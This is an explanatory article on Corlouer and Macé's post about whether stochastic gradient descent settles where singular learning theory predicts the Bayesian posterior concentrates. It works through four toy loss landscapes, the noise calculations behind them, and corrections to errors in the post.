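# Guillaume Corlouer on singular learning theory and stochastic gradient descent

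## The post and the theory behind it

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory (SLT) to describe Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same behaviour. The theory predicts which settings a Bayesian learner will favour as the amount of data grows. Engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than Bayesian inference, so SLT's theorems may not hold for the networks they train. SGD starts from a random setting and takes many small steps to reduce the error, each computed from a random batch of data.

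Guillaume Corlouer and Nicolas Macé, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, on 16 June 2024. They asked whether SGD settles where singular learning theory predicts a Bayesian learner would, and found that it sometimes does. In toy problems with one or two parameters, SGD moved toward the flattest minimum when the loss at the point it was leaving curved upward in at least one direction. Where the loss was flat in every direction, SGD stalled, in one case without any barrier to stop it, while the Bayesian posterior kept concentrating at the flattest point.

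Corlouer's CV, dated January 2025 and still online on 14 January 2026, lists master's degrees in theoretical physics (2014) and mathematics (2016), then two years of doctoral research in algebraic geometry and representation theory at Paris-Saclay. Watanabe's proofs rely on algebraic geometry. Corlouer left that field for a PhD in informatics at the University of Sussex (2023), on how information flows between regions of the human cortex during visual perception. He did the work for the post as a 2023 summer fellow, and then a 2024 research affiliate, of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), an AI safety research programme.

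Corlouer has written very little else on the subject. His CV lists this one post on the theory and a 2023 talk on the same project. On 27 April 2026, his Alignment Forum profile showed only *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*. He also gave feedback on *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, a 2023 introductory series of posts. By January 2026, he described his work as applying information theory to the interpretability of neural networks.

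### Measuring how flat a minimum is

Consider a model with two parameters that multiplies its input x by their product, so that its output is w₁w₂x. If the training outputs are pure noise, the model does best by outputting zero, and its expected loss is w₁²w₂², up to constants. The model's loss landscape is this loss plotted as a height over the plane of parameters. Its minima form a cross, because the product w₁w₂ is zero at every point on either axis. Corlouer and Macé's models have the same form, with other polynomials in place of w₁w₂.

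The usual tool for describing a minimum is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure curvature in each direction. At a critical point, where the gradient is zero, a direction with eigenvalue zero is called degenerate, and the point itself is degenerate if it has at least one such direction. For the loss w₁²w₂², the Hessian at (1, 0) has eigenvalue 2 across the w₁-axis and 0 along it, so one direction is degenerate. At the origin, where the two axes cross, both directions are degenerate.

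Watanabe's theory measures volume instead of curvature. Fix a minimum w*, allow the loss to rise by a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters that stay within it. As ε shrinks, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and m is the multiplicity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted Watanabe's global quantity to single minima in this way, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability research, gives the same definition. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so the minimum is more degenerate.

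If a model has a single parameter w and its loss is w^(2k), the loss is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/(2k)), so the volume is 2ε^(1/(2k)) and λ = 1/(2k).

| Loss | Second derivative at 0 | V at ε = 0.01 | V at ε = 0.000001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0.63 | 0.063 | 1/4 |
| w⁶ | 0 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 1/6 |

Making the tolerance ten thousand times tighter shrinks the volume around the quadratic minimum by a factor of 100 and the volume around the sixth-power minimum by a factor of less than 5.

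The table also shows why a zero Hessian does not determine λ. The second derivatives of w⁴ and w⁶ are both zero at the minimum, and the two functions differ there only in their higher derivatives. In two dimensions, the Hessian can also differ between points with the same λ. On the cross of minima, it has one zero eigenvalue at (1, 0) and two at the origin, yet λ is 1/2 at both. The multiplicity rises from 1 at (1, 0) to 2 at the origin, but this enlarges the region of low loss around the origin only by a factor that grows like −log ε. Multiplicity therefore acts as a tie-breaker between points with equal λ.

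For a loss that is locally a product of powers, w₁^(2k₁) w₂^(2k₂), λ is the smaller of 1/(2k₁) and 1/(2k₂), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. For a general loss, Watanabe's method first uses Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry, to find coordinates in which the loss is locally a product of powers. The change of coordinates distorts volume, so the formula becomes λ = min (h + 1)/(2k), where h is the power to which each coordinate appears in the distortion.

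*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* mistakenly gives λ as min(1/k₁, 1/k₂), which is twice the standard value. The error doesn't change the ranking of minima by degeneracy, which is all that Corlouer and Macé use, but putting their λ into the formulas below would give wrong numbers.

A low λ also doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned something simple. Lau and colleagues built a one-parameter model that blends an identity function, weighted by w⁸, with a random lookup table, weighted by 1 − w⁸. The identity function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16. λ measures how much room a particular model has for a solution in its parameter space, and this model has far more room for the lookup table.

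### Free energy and the Bayesian phase transition

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over parameters w before any data arrive. After n data points it has a posterior, which is proportional to the prior times exp(−nLₙ(w)), where the loss Lₙ(w) is the average negative log-likelihood of those points. The posterior weight of a region of parameter space is proportional to the integral of this product over the region. The region's free energy is minus the logarithm of that integral, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight.

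The volume law leads to the free energy by a rough argument. A parameter whose loss exceeds the region's minimum by much more than 1/n gets an exponentially small share, so the region's weight is about exp(−nL), with L the loss at the minimum, times the volume within tolerance 1/n. By the law above that volume is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n

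The rigorous version has an error term that stays bounded in probability as n grows. One of its technical conditions is that the chosen minimum is at least as degenerate as any equally good nearby point.

The first term rewards fit and grows linearly in n. The second charges for lack of room and grows only logarithmically. With little data the second can dominate, and with enough data the first must. Suppose region A has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 1, while region B has an excess loss of 0 and λ = 10, with m = 1 for both. Then

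F(A) − F(B) = 0.01n − 9 log n

At n = 1,000 this is 10 − 62 = −52, and A outweighs B by a factor of e⁵², although B fits better. The difference reaches zero where n = 900 log n, which is near n = 8,100. From there on B holds more of the weight. The switch is quick: at 7,600 data points the odds favour A by about 85 to 1, and at 8,600 they favour B by about 85 to 1. The constant terms that the formula drops would shift the crossing somewhat, by about 110 data points for each unit of difference between the regions. A shift of most of the posterior weight from one region to another as data accumulate is a Bayesian phase transition. (Doubling both coefficients, as the post's formula would, moves this one to about n = 17,600.)

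All the minima in the post's toy landscapes have zero loss, so the linear term cancels and no trade-off remains. The theory then predicts that the posterior will concentrate at the point with the lowest λ, though this may happen slowly as the data grows. The odds between two minima of equal loss grow as n raised to the difference in λ, which is 1/12 for a w⁴ minimum against a w⁶ minimum. Ignoring constants, a tenfold preference for the flatter one takes a trillion data points. The prediction is a theorem about the limit of infinite data, and a finite experiment can be far from that limit.

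Watanabe proved the core theorems over about twenty years, but *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* describes their relevance to modern deep learning as still speculative. Much of the doubt comes from SGD.

### SGD and the quadratic case

At each step SGD draws a batch of B data points, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, and moves the parameters against it by a distance set by the learning rate η. The batch gradient differs from the gradient of the expected loss l. Writing ξ for the expected gradient minus the batch gradient splits the step into two parts:

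w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇l(w(t)) + ηξ(w(t))

The first part is drift, a step downhill on the loss landscape. The second is SGD noise, which averages to zero and has a covariance that depends on the parameters' position in the landscape.

Corlouer and Macé run SGD many times from random starting points and compare the distribution of the runs after t steps with the Bayesian posterior after the same t batches. The random starting points serve as the prior. A posterior assigns weight to every region at once, so the weight of a distant region can rise directly, whereas an SGD run has to reach that region step by step.

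The two can still match for one kind of minimum. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, studied SGD with a constant learning rate, which keeps jittering around a minimum. They assumed that the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, and that the noise is Gaussian with a full-rank covariance that is constant near the minimum. They also assumed that the loss is quadratic with a positive definite Hessian, meaning it curves upward in every direction. Under these assumptions, the jitter has a Gaussian stationary distribution.

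In one dimension, with curvature a, noise variance c per data point and N data points in all, the variance of that distribution is ηc/(2aB). The posterior is Gaussian too, with variance 1/(Na). The two agree exactly when

η = 2B/(Nc)

The curvature cancels, so the same learning rate works for sharp and shallow quadratic minima. With D parameters, the noise usually differs between directions, so no single rate matches them all. The best single rate uses the average noise variance over the D directions in place of c. A separate rate for each direction, or more generally a matrix of rates proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance, restores the exact match. In tests on linear regression, Mandt and colleagues found that the spread of the SGD iterates was close to the predicted spread.

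The argument breaks down at a degenerate minimum. When a = 0, both variances become infinite, which is wrong for the posterior. With loss w⁴, the posterior has the shape exp(−Nw⁴), which is not Gaussian and has a finite width of about N^(−1/4). The assumption about noise also fails in Corlouer and Macé's models, where the noise vanishes along degenerate directions. Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good* that Gaussian approximations built on the Hessian are inappropriate for neural networks in general. *From Global to Local* (2025) likewise treats it as an error to picture a network's posterior as a set of isolated Gaussian peaks.

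Even where its assumptions hold, the 2017 result covers only the neighbourhood of one minimum. Mandt and colleagues note that the time to escape over a barrier typically grows exponentially with the barrier's height, so they treat SGD as confined to one basin. A Bayesian phase transition is a change of basin, so the result cannot show whether SGD would follow one. In *Almost Bayesian* (2026), Hennick and De Baerdemacker still called the relation between SGD and Bayesian sampling in neural networks a long-standing open question.

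Some evidence from real networks linked SGD noise to degeneracy. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs. They found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (a variant of SGD that carries over part of each previous step) were all associated with a lower estimated λ and better test accuracy. However, nobody knows the true λ of such a network, and a trend across training settings does not show whether the runs end up distributed like the posterior. Corlouer and Macé instead used landscapes small enough to work out λ by hand and plot the posterior next to the runs.

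## Four toy landscapes: where SGD and the Bayesian posterior agree and part

All four landscapes in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* come from models of the form f(w, x) = Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in the parameters. The inputs and targets are independent draws from standard normal distributions, so the targets are pure noise, the loss is Q(w)² up to constants, and the minima are where Q is zero. Using pure noise as the target loses no generality, because a linear trend in the data would only shift Q by a constant.

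Two of the landscapes have one parameter and two minima separated by a barrier. The other two have two parameters and a line of minima through the origin, with no barrier along it. In each pair, SGD ends up where the posterior concentrates on one landscape but not on the other.

| | Loss | λ at the less degenerate minimum | λ at the more degenerate minimum | Posterior odds for the latter grow like | SGD runs |
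|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | 1/2 at −w₀ | 1/4 at w₀ | n^(1/4) | leave −w₀ for w₀ |
| 2 | (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴ | 1/4 at −w₀ | 1/6 at w₀ | n^(1/12) | stay where they start |
| 3 | (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | 1/2 on the line | 1/3 at the origin | n^(1/6) | creep toward the origin |
| 4 | (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | 1/4 on the line, m = 1 | 1/4 at the origin, m = 2 | log n | stop at the line |

The λ values and growth rates in the table follow from the volume law and Watanabe's formula. The post gives no λ values for these landscapes. Where the table omits m, it is 1.

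### Two minima and a barrier

In the first experiment, w₀ is 1.8. The loss is a steep parabola near −w₀ and a flat-bottomed quartic near w₀. Corlouer and Macé started 10,000 runs at random points between the two minima and trained each for 500 steps, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20 from a set of 10,000 data points. The top of the barrier is at −w₀/3, so about a third of the runs began on the steep side. The fraction still on that side fell exponentially, and nearly all of those runs soon crossed to the flat minimum.

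The posterior also favours the flat minimum. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, from the *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* series, analyses this landscape with w₀ = 1, where the second derivative is 32 at the sharp minimum and 0 at the flat one. Numerical integration shows that the region around the flat minimum holds more of the posterior than the region around the sharp one, whatever the number of data points.

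With w₀ = 1.8 the odds are easy to estimate. Both minima have zero loss, so under a uniform prior each one's share of the posterior is proportional to the width of its peak. If the average loss on n data points is close to the expected loss, which is Q²/2 once the constants are back in, the widths are about

√(2π/(168n)) at −w₀ and 1.81/(6.48n)^(1/4) at w₀

The posterior's odds in favor of the flat minimum are 19 to 1 after 100 data points and 59 to 1 after 10,000. These odds grow as a small power of the amount of data, while the SGD runs' odds grow exponentially with the number of steps. Both distributions eventually concentrate on the flat minimum, but Corlouer and Macé observe that their shapes differ at any finite time.

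Whether SGD and the posterior agree on the destination also depends on the learning rate, which doesn't appear in the posterior. When Corlouer and Macé varied the settings, SGD escaped the sharp minimum only when the learning rate was above about 0.007 and w₀ was above about 1.6. The second threshold implies that SGD would stay in the sharp minimum at w₀ = 1, where the posterior still puts more probability near the flat one.

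Raising w₀ moves the minima apart, which makes the barrier higher and the sharp minimum sharper. Between w₀ = 1.6 and w₀ = 1.8, the barrier doubles in height and the curvature at −w₀ grows by 60%. But runs escape more easily at 1.8, so sharpness matters more than the height of the barrier. Larger batches slow the escape only a little, which is unsurprising because SGD noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size.

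This pattern makes it unclear how much of the escape is due to noise. Even without noise, gradient descent is unstable at a quadratic minimum when the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, because each step overshoots by more than the last. With the batch loss as the post defines it, the curvature at −w₀ is (2w₀)⁴, or 168 at w₀ = 1.8. Multiplied by a learning rate of 0.01, that gives 1.68, which is just inside the stable range. However, the gradient formula printed in the post is twice the derivative of that loss. If the code used the printed formula, the product was 3.36 and the sharp minimum was unstable even without noise. The minimum would then become unstable above w₀ = 1.58 for a learning rate of 0.01, and above a learning rate of 0.006 for w₀ = 1.8, both close to the reported thresholds. The first experiment may therefore show mainly that SGD with a large learning rate can't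 settle in a narrow basin.

The second experiment replaces the sharp minimum with a flat one. The loss is (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴, so both minima have zero curvature, and the one at w₀ is more degenerate. In Corlouer and Macé's simulations, no run that started in the basin of −w₀ left it, with or without momentum, though in principle an unlucky series of batches could push a run over the barrier. The text gives no learning rate or value of w₀ for this experiment, so it is hard to tell how much the result depends on them.

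More runs ended at the flatter minimum only because more of them started in its basin. The top of the barrier is at −w₀/5, so when starting points are drawn uniformly between the minima, 60% of runs start in the basin of w₀ and 40% in the other.

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* contrasts this with a posterior that eventually concentrates completely at w₀, but that takes a great deal of data. Suppose w₀ is again 1.8. At n = 5,000, the peak at w₀ is about 0.21 wide and the peak at −w₀ about 0.038, so the odds favor w₀ by roughly 6 to 1. These odds grow as n^(1/12), so a thousand times more data multiplies them by only 1.8. At realistic sample sizes, the posterior has about 85% of its weight at the flatter minimum, compared with 60% of the SGD runs.

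The starting points determine how SGD runs split between basins, so if 99% of them start in the basin of −w₀, 99% finish there. The prior's influence on the posterior, by contrast, fades as data accumulates. As long as the prior gives some weight to the neighbourhood of w₀, enough data will move nearly all of the posterior's weight there.

### A line of minima through the origin

A barrier could keep SGD from reaching a minimum, so the two-parameter landscapes remove it. In the third experiment, the loss is (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁². It is zero on the whole line w₁ = 0, so a run could move along that line to the origin without the loss increasing. Away from the origin, the loss curves upward across the line and is flat along it. At the origin, the Hessian is zero in both directions.

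Corlouer and Macé followed 1,000 runs for 5,000 steps. The gradient of the expected loss is zero everywhere on the line, but noise kept pushing the runs off it in the curved direction, so they zigzagged across the line and drifted along it toward the origin. The runs slowed greatly as they approached the origin, and their distribution had not moved all the way there by the end. The final distribution differed from the posterior. Corlouer and Macé conjecture that both would become a single spike at the origin if training continued forever.

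The fourth experiment changes one exponent, making the loss (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴, which is flat to second order across the line as well as along it. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20, the 1,000 runs moved toward the line and stopped there. Their distance from the origin then stayed constant. After 5,000 steps they were still spread widely along the line, and adding momentum didn't get them moving again.

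*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* presents this stopping as its clearest departure from the Bayesian prediction, because the posterior concentrates at the origin and no barrier keeps the runs from reaching it. The runs do stop, but given the values of λ, the posterior favors the origin less strongly than this contrast implies.

On the line and away from the origin, w₂ is nearly constant. The loss is then a constant times w₁² in the third experiment and a constant times w₁⁴ in the fourth, so λ is 1/2 and 1/4. At the origin neither loss is a product of powers of w₁ and w₂. Polar coordinates put both into that form. With w₁ = r cos θ and w₂ = r sin θ, the two losses become

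(3) r⁶ cos²θ

(4) r⁸ cos⁴θ

A small patch of the plane has area r dr dθ, so the change of coordinates introduces a factor of r. In Watanabe's formula, (h + 1)/(2k), h is therefore 1 for the radius and 0 for the angle. Near the line, cos θ shrinks in proportion to the angle from it.

For the third landscape, the radius gives (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3 and the angle gives 1/2. The smaller value is λ = 1/3, and only the radius attains it, so m = 1. The origin is strictly more degenerate than the line. For the fourth landscape, the radius gives (1 + 1)/8 = 1/4 and the angle also gives 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 2.

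The area of the low-loss region confirms this. At a given angle, the fourth loss stays below ε out to a radius of ε^(1/8)/|cos θ|^(1/2), so the area is ε^(1/4)/2 times the integral of 1/|cos θ|. That integral diverges at the line cos θ = 0, and cutting the region off at a fixed distance from the origin leaves a factor of −log ε. For the third landscape, the corresponding integrand is |cos θ|^(−2/3), which has a finite integral, so no logarithm appears.

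In the fourth experiment, the origin and the rest of the line have the same λ and differ only in the tie-breaker. Subtracting their free energies, using the formula from Lau and colleagues, cancels the λ log n terms and leaves only the log log n term, so the odds in favour of the origin grow like log n.

The shape of the posterior along the line also shows this. The loss is zero everywhere on the line, so the posterior forms a ridge of constant height that varies only in width. The width is proportional to 1/w₂² in the third experiment and to 1/|w₂| in the fourth. In the fourth, the ridge widens toward the origin until it is about n^(−1/8) away. At n = 5,000 that distance is about 0.34, so the posterior is not sharply concentrated at the origin.

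A uniform prior on the square where both parameters lie between −2 and 2 puts 25% of its weight on the strip where w₂ is between −0.5 and 0.5. The posterior's weight on that strip, again calculated with the expected loss in place of the average loss, grows as follows.

| Data points | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 76% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 53% |
| 5 million | 93% | 59% |
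| 5 billion | 98% | 68% |

The post plots the fourth posterior for 5,000 data points, although 5,000 SGD steps with batches of 20 draw 100,000. With either number, about half of the posterior is near the origin, compared with a quarter of SGD runs if they stay evenly spread. This gap widens with more data, but the posterior is not strongly concentrated at the origin, because half its weight is elsewhere on the line.

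The post has a second error, besides its doubled formula for λ, that makes this hard to notice. Corlouer and Macé write that the origin in the fourth landscape has a "higher local learning coefficient" than the rest of the line and is therefore more degenerate. But under their definition a more degenerate point has a lower λ, and the origin has the same λ as the rest of the line, so it isn't more degenerate.

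Changing the loss in the fourth experiment to (w₁² + w₂²)⁴w₁⁴ would break the tie in λ. λ would be 1/6 at the origin and still 1/4 on the line, so the posterior odds in favor of the origin would grow as n^(1/12), as in the second experiment. The line would still be flat to second order in both directions, and the gradient of every batch would still vanish on it, so SGD should still stop there. The modified experiment would then have a strict difference in λ without the barrier present in the second experiment.

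The minima in all four landscapes fit equally well, so the posterior doesn't trade accuracy for simplicity. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* gives an example of this tradeoff, using the first landscape with w₀ = 1 but raising the loss at the flat minimum by 0.1. With few data points, the posterior puts more mass near the flat minimum. At about n = 17 it switches to the sharp one, where the better fit now outweighs the flat minimum's lower λ. Corlouer and Macé did not run SGD on a landscape of this kind, so their experiments don't test whether SGD would follow such a Bayesian phase transition.

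## Why SGD stops on degenerate directions

Corlouer and Macé explain the stalled runs with a calculation in the appendix to *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*. It gives the size of the SGD noise in each direction and shows that, at a zero-loss point, the noise is zero in any direction where the curvature is zero.

### Noise and curvature

The models output Q(w)x, and the loss on one data point is (y − Qx)²/2, so each data point contributes the gradient −x(y − Qx)∇Q. All these gradients point along ∇Q and differ only in sign and length. If the inputs have variance v_x and the targets variance v_y, the covariance of the noise on a batch of B points is

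Σ = (v_x/B)(v_y + 2v_xQ²)∇Q∇Qᵀ

The Hessian of the expected loss is

H = v_x(∇Q∇Qᵀ + Q∇²Q)

At a zero-loss point, Q is zero, so the second term is also zero and the noise covariance is Σ = (v_y/B)H. Both variances are 1 in the experiments, so Σ is exactly H/B.

These formulas use the gradient derived from the post's definition of the loss. The gradient printed in the post is twice as large, so if the code used that one, the calculations below need 2η in place of η.

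The relation also holds beyond polynomials. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) derives it from the Fisher identity, which holds for any loss that is a negative log-likelihood. Under this identity, the covariance of a single example's gradient equals the expected Hessian if the data come from the distribution that the model predicts. The toy models meet this condition wherever Q is zero, because both their predictions and the targets are then pure noise.

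Evidence from neural networks is mixed on whether the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) reports a correlation of up to 0.999 between the two matrices in a three-layer network trained on images of handwritten digits. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) argues that proportionality needs restrictive conditions that deep networks typically violate, and finds that the noise covariance instead follows the average of the squared Hessians of individual examples. If this is right, SGD need not stick in a direction that is flat on average, because the direction can still be noisy when the loss curves upward for some examples and downward for others.

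Corlouer and Macé also claim that Σ and H are proportional in the neighborhood of a zero-loss point, and this is wrong in two dimensions. Take Q = w₁w₂, whose minima form a cross. With both variances equal to 1, the matrices at (0.1, 0.1) are

H = 0.01 × [1 2; 2 1]

Σ ≈ (0.01/B) × [1 1; 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. H has eigenvalues 0.03 and −0.01, so the loss curves upward in one direction and downward in another. Σ has rank one, with no noise at all in the direction of downward curvature. The same mismatch occurs at every point off the cross, however close to the origin. What does survive is weaker. For a product of powers, corresponding entries of the two matrices shrink at the same rate, but the ratio between them varies from entry to entry.

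The post's summary makes the stronger claim that noise falls to zero faster along more degenerate directions. That holds for separate one-parameter minima, where the noise variance near a zero of w^k shrinks like w^(2k−2), but it fails for two directions at one point. For example, if Q = w₁w₂², the loss is flatter in w₂ than in w₁, yet at any point with w₁ = w₂ the noise in w₂ has four times the variance of the noise in w₁.

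Neither mistake affects the explanation of the fourth experiment, which depends only on the exact result on the line of minima. A footnote in the post proves that result without using the faulty approximation.

### Movement along a flat valley

SGD can move along a direction even when the noise along it is zero. In the third landscape, (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², the curvature and the noise along the line w₁ = 0 are both zero, yet the runs still move along it. They do this by zigzagging, because once noise has pushed a run off the line, the loss slopes down toward the origin. Corlouer and Macé don't calculate how fast this moves a run, but the calculation is short.

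Without noise, a run would stop on the line in both two-parameter landscapes. Near the line, descent in very small steps keeps w₂² − 2w₁² constant in the third landscape and w₂² − w₁² constant in the fourth, so the run slides slightly toward the origin before stopping at w₁ = 0. Runs that start further away slide more. A run from (1, 1) reaches the line at w₂ = 0.5 in the third landscape and at 0.71 in the fourth. Some of the movement toward the origin in both experiments therefore comes from ordinary descent, and runs that start evenly spread over a square don't end evenly spread along the line.

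Noise adds a second movement in the third landscape. Near the line, the loss (with its factor of 1/2) is about w₂⁴w₁²/2. The curvature across the line is w₂⁴ and the noise variance is w₂⁴/B. Balancing the two gives w₁ a variance of about η/(2B), whatever the value of w₂. The slope along the line is 2w₂³w₁², so the average change in w₂ per step is

Δw₂ ≈ −η²w₂³/B

With η = 0.01 and B = 20, a run starting at w₂ = 1 reaches about 0.98 after 5,000 steps. It needs 300,000 steps to reach 0.5 and another 1.2 million to reach 0.25. With the doubled gradient, it would reach 0.91 in 5,000 steps.

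That is slow enough that SGD would look stuck. The post may show clearer movement because its plots of distance from the origin come from runs with momentum. A momentum coefficient of 0.9, a common choice, makes the effective learning rate ten times larger and the drift a hundred times faster. A run starting at 1 would then reach about 0.4 in 5,000 steps. The post doesn't state its coefficient, so this explanation is a guess.

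In the fourth landscape, (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴, Q is about w₁²w₂² near the line and ∇Q is zero on it. Every batch gives a zero gradient there, so no batch pushes the weights sideways to start the zigzag. Runs that begin elsewhere never reach the line, because w₁ shrinks only like one over the square root of the number of steps. At w₂ = 1, w₁ is still about 0.07 after 5,000 steps. The noise at that distance moves w₂ by roughly 0.001 over the whole run.

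In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) proved a general result that gives the same drift. They add fresh random noise of variance σ² to the training targets at every step. SGD then approaches a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty. For small learning rates, the penalty is ησ²/(4B) times the Hessian's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues). On the line in the third landscape, the trace is w₂⁴, and a gradient step on the penalty changes w₂ by −η²w₂³/B, exactly as above. On the line in the fourth landscape, the trace is zero everywhere, so the penalty is constant and produces no movement.

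The post's claim that SGD can escape along non-degenerate directions depends on targets that the model can't fit perfectly, a condition the post leaves implicit. Damian and colleagues note that ordinary SGD, without added label noise, stays stuck at any minimum that fits every training example, because each example's gradient is zero there. Likewise, in the post's formula, if v_y is zero, Σ vanishes wherever Q does, including in sharply curved directions, so the runs would stop on the line in the third landscape too.

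This effect also depends on the curvature changing along the valley. If the loss were w₁², noise would keep moving w₁ and w₂ would never change. When the curvature changes, SGD moves toward lower curvature whether or not λ is lower there. *Learning the identity* (2026) gives an example in which the minima form a hyperbola, w₁w₂ = 1 in suitable coordinates. SGD drifts along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), where the expected squared gradient is smallest. By the volume law, every point on the hyperbola has λ = 1/2 and multiplicity 1, so the posterior stays spread along the curve however much data there is. This is the reverse of the post's fourth experiment, where the posterior concentrates and SGD doesn't.

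Existing theorems cover the third landscape better than the fourth. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) discusses a 2022 proof by Li and colleagues that describes how SGD moves along a set of minima. The proof assumes that the set is smooth and that the loss curves upward in every direction across it. This assumption holds along the third landscape's line of minima except at the origin, but it holds nowhere along the fourth's.

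### Jumping out of the sharp minimum

In the first experiment, the runs left a sharp minimum and crossed a barrier to a flat one. Corlouer and Macé suggest in a footnote that a rare batch moves a run far from the minimum, where the gradient is so steep that the next step may carry it across. The noise formula supports the idea of a jump. At the top of the barrier the derivative of Q is zero, so every batch gradient is zero there too. (Σ and H aren't proportional here either, since the curvature at the top is strongly negative.) The noise grows at first as a run climbs but falls to zero at the top, so a run that moved continuously would never get there, and a run can cross only by clearing the top in a single step.

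Theories that treat SGD as diffusion over a barrier can't explain such quick escapes. Xie and colleagues derive a mean escape time that grows exponentially with the batch size times the barrier height, divided by the learning rate. In the first experiment, that exponent is at least 570, or 285 with the doubled gradient, yet nearly all the runs escaped within 500 steps. Their formula also implies that doubling the batch size roughly squares the escape time, but Corlouer and Macé found that batch size had only a small effect.

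Overshooting is a better explanation. At the sharp minimum, the learning rate times the curvature is about 1.7, not far below the stability limit of 2. A batch's curvature is proportional to its mean squared input, so it varies between batches, and with batches of 20, about a quarter exceed the limit. The loss is also steeper on the outer side of the minimum, so one average step from a point 0.49 beyond the minimum on that side crosses the top of the barrier.

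This explains why sharpness mattered more than the barrier's height in the post's tests. A jump doesn't climb the barrier, so only the distance to the top matters, which is 2w₀/3. Raising w₀ from 1.6 to 1.8 increases that distance by 12.5% but increases the curvature by 60%.

The spread between batches is another reason to suspect that the code used the doubled gradient. If the other settings matched the first experiment, the learning rate times the curvature at the reported threshold of w₀ = 1.6 was 1.05 with the correct gradient. Fewer than one batch in a hundred would then overshoot by more than the run's displacement, so frequent escapes would be surprising. The doubled gradient would also explain the weak effect of batch size, because runs could then escape without noise.

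The same limit appears in real networks. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that when each step uses the whole dataset, the largest Hessian eigenvalue tends to settle near 2/η. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found that under SGD, the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient settles at 2/η instead. The largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian is generally below 2/η, consistent with the old observation that small batches and large learning rates lead to flatter minima. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives a formula for this gap, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size.

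None of this can happen at the flat minima of the second landscape, where the curvature is zero. Both the gradient and the noise shrink as SGD approaches a minimum, so its steps there are far too small to cross the barrier.

### Trapping in larger networks

The best evidence that vanishing noise traps SGD in real networks comes from *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies invariant sets, which are sets of parameters that SGD can't leave once inside, whatever batches it draws. Two kinds are common. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, they stay zero, provided the neuron's activation function is zero at zero. If two neurons in a layer have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. In both cases the network behaves like a smaller one.

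SGD can also be drawn toward such a set from outside. In one dimension, with the set at zero, Chen and colleagues show that it attracts nearby runs if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

where L is the loss and D, the strength of the diffusion, is proportional to η/B. Noise proportional to the distance from the set multiplies that distance by a random factor at each step, and the typical result of many such factors is a decline. Enough noise can therefore hold SGD at a point where the training loss has a local maximum. The line in the fourth landscape is an invariant set of this type. For fixed w₂, the curvature across it is zero and D″ is positive, so the noise itself helps to pull runs onto the line.

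Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in practice by training two image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They replaced the usual ReLU activation with a smooth one because ReLU's extra symmetry might enlarge the invariant sets. After training, many layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates typically left fewer independent neurons, while batch size had no simple effect. Keeping the learning rate high for longer before lowering it also left fewer independent neurons and improved final test accuracy.

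These results support the post's mechanism, but they don't show networks stalling as the runs in the fourth landscape do. A network inside an invariant set can keep training as a smaller network, whereas SGD stops at every point on the fourth landscape's line. Collapse also tends to move SGD toward simpler solutions, which the Bayesian posterior often favors too. But with enough data, the posterior shifts away from a simple solution that fits worse, while sufficiently noisy SGD can remain there.

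In *SGD vs GD*, Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion found a similar contrast in two-layer linear networks. Gradient descent without noise preserves the rank of the weights, but SGD with label noise reduces it from any starting point.

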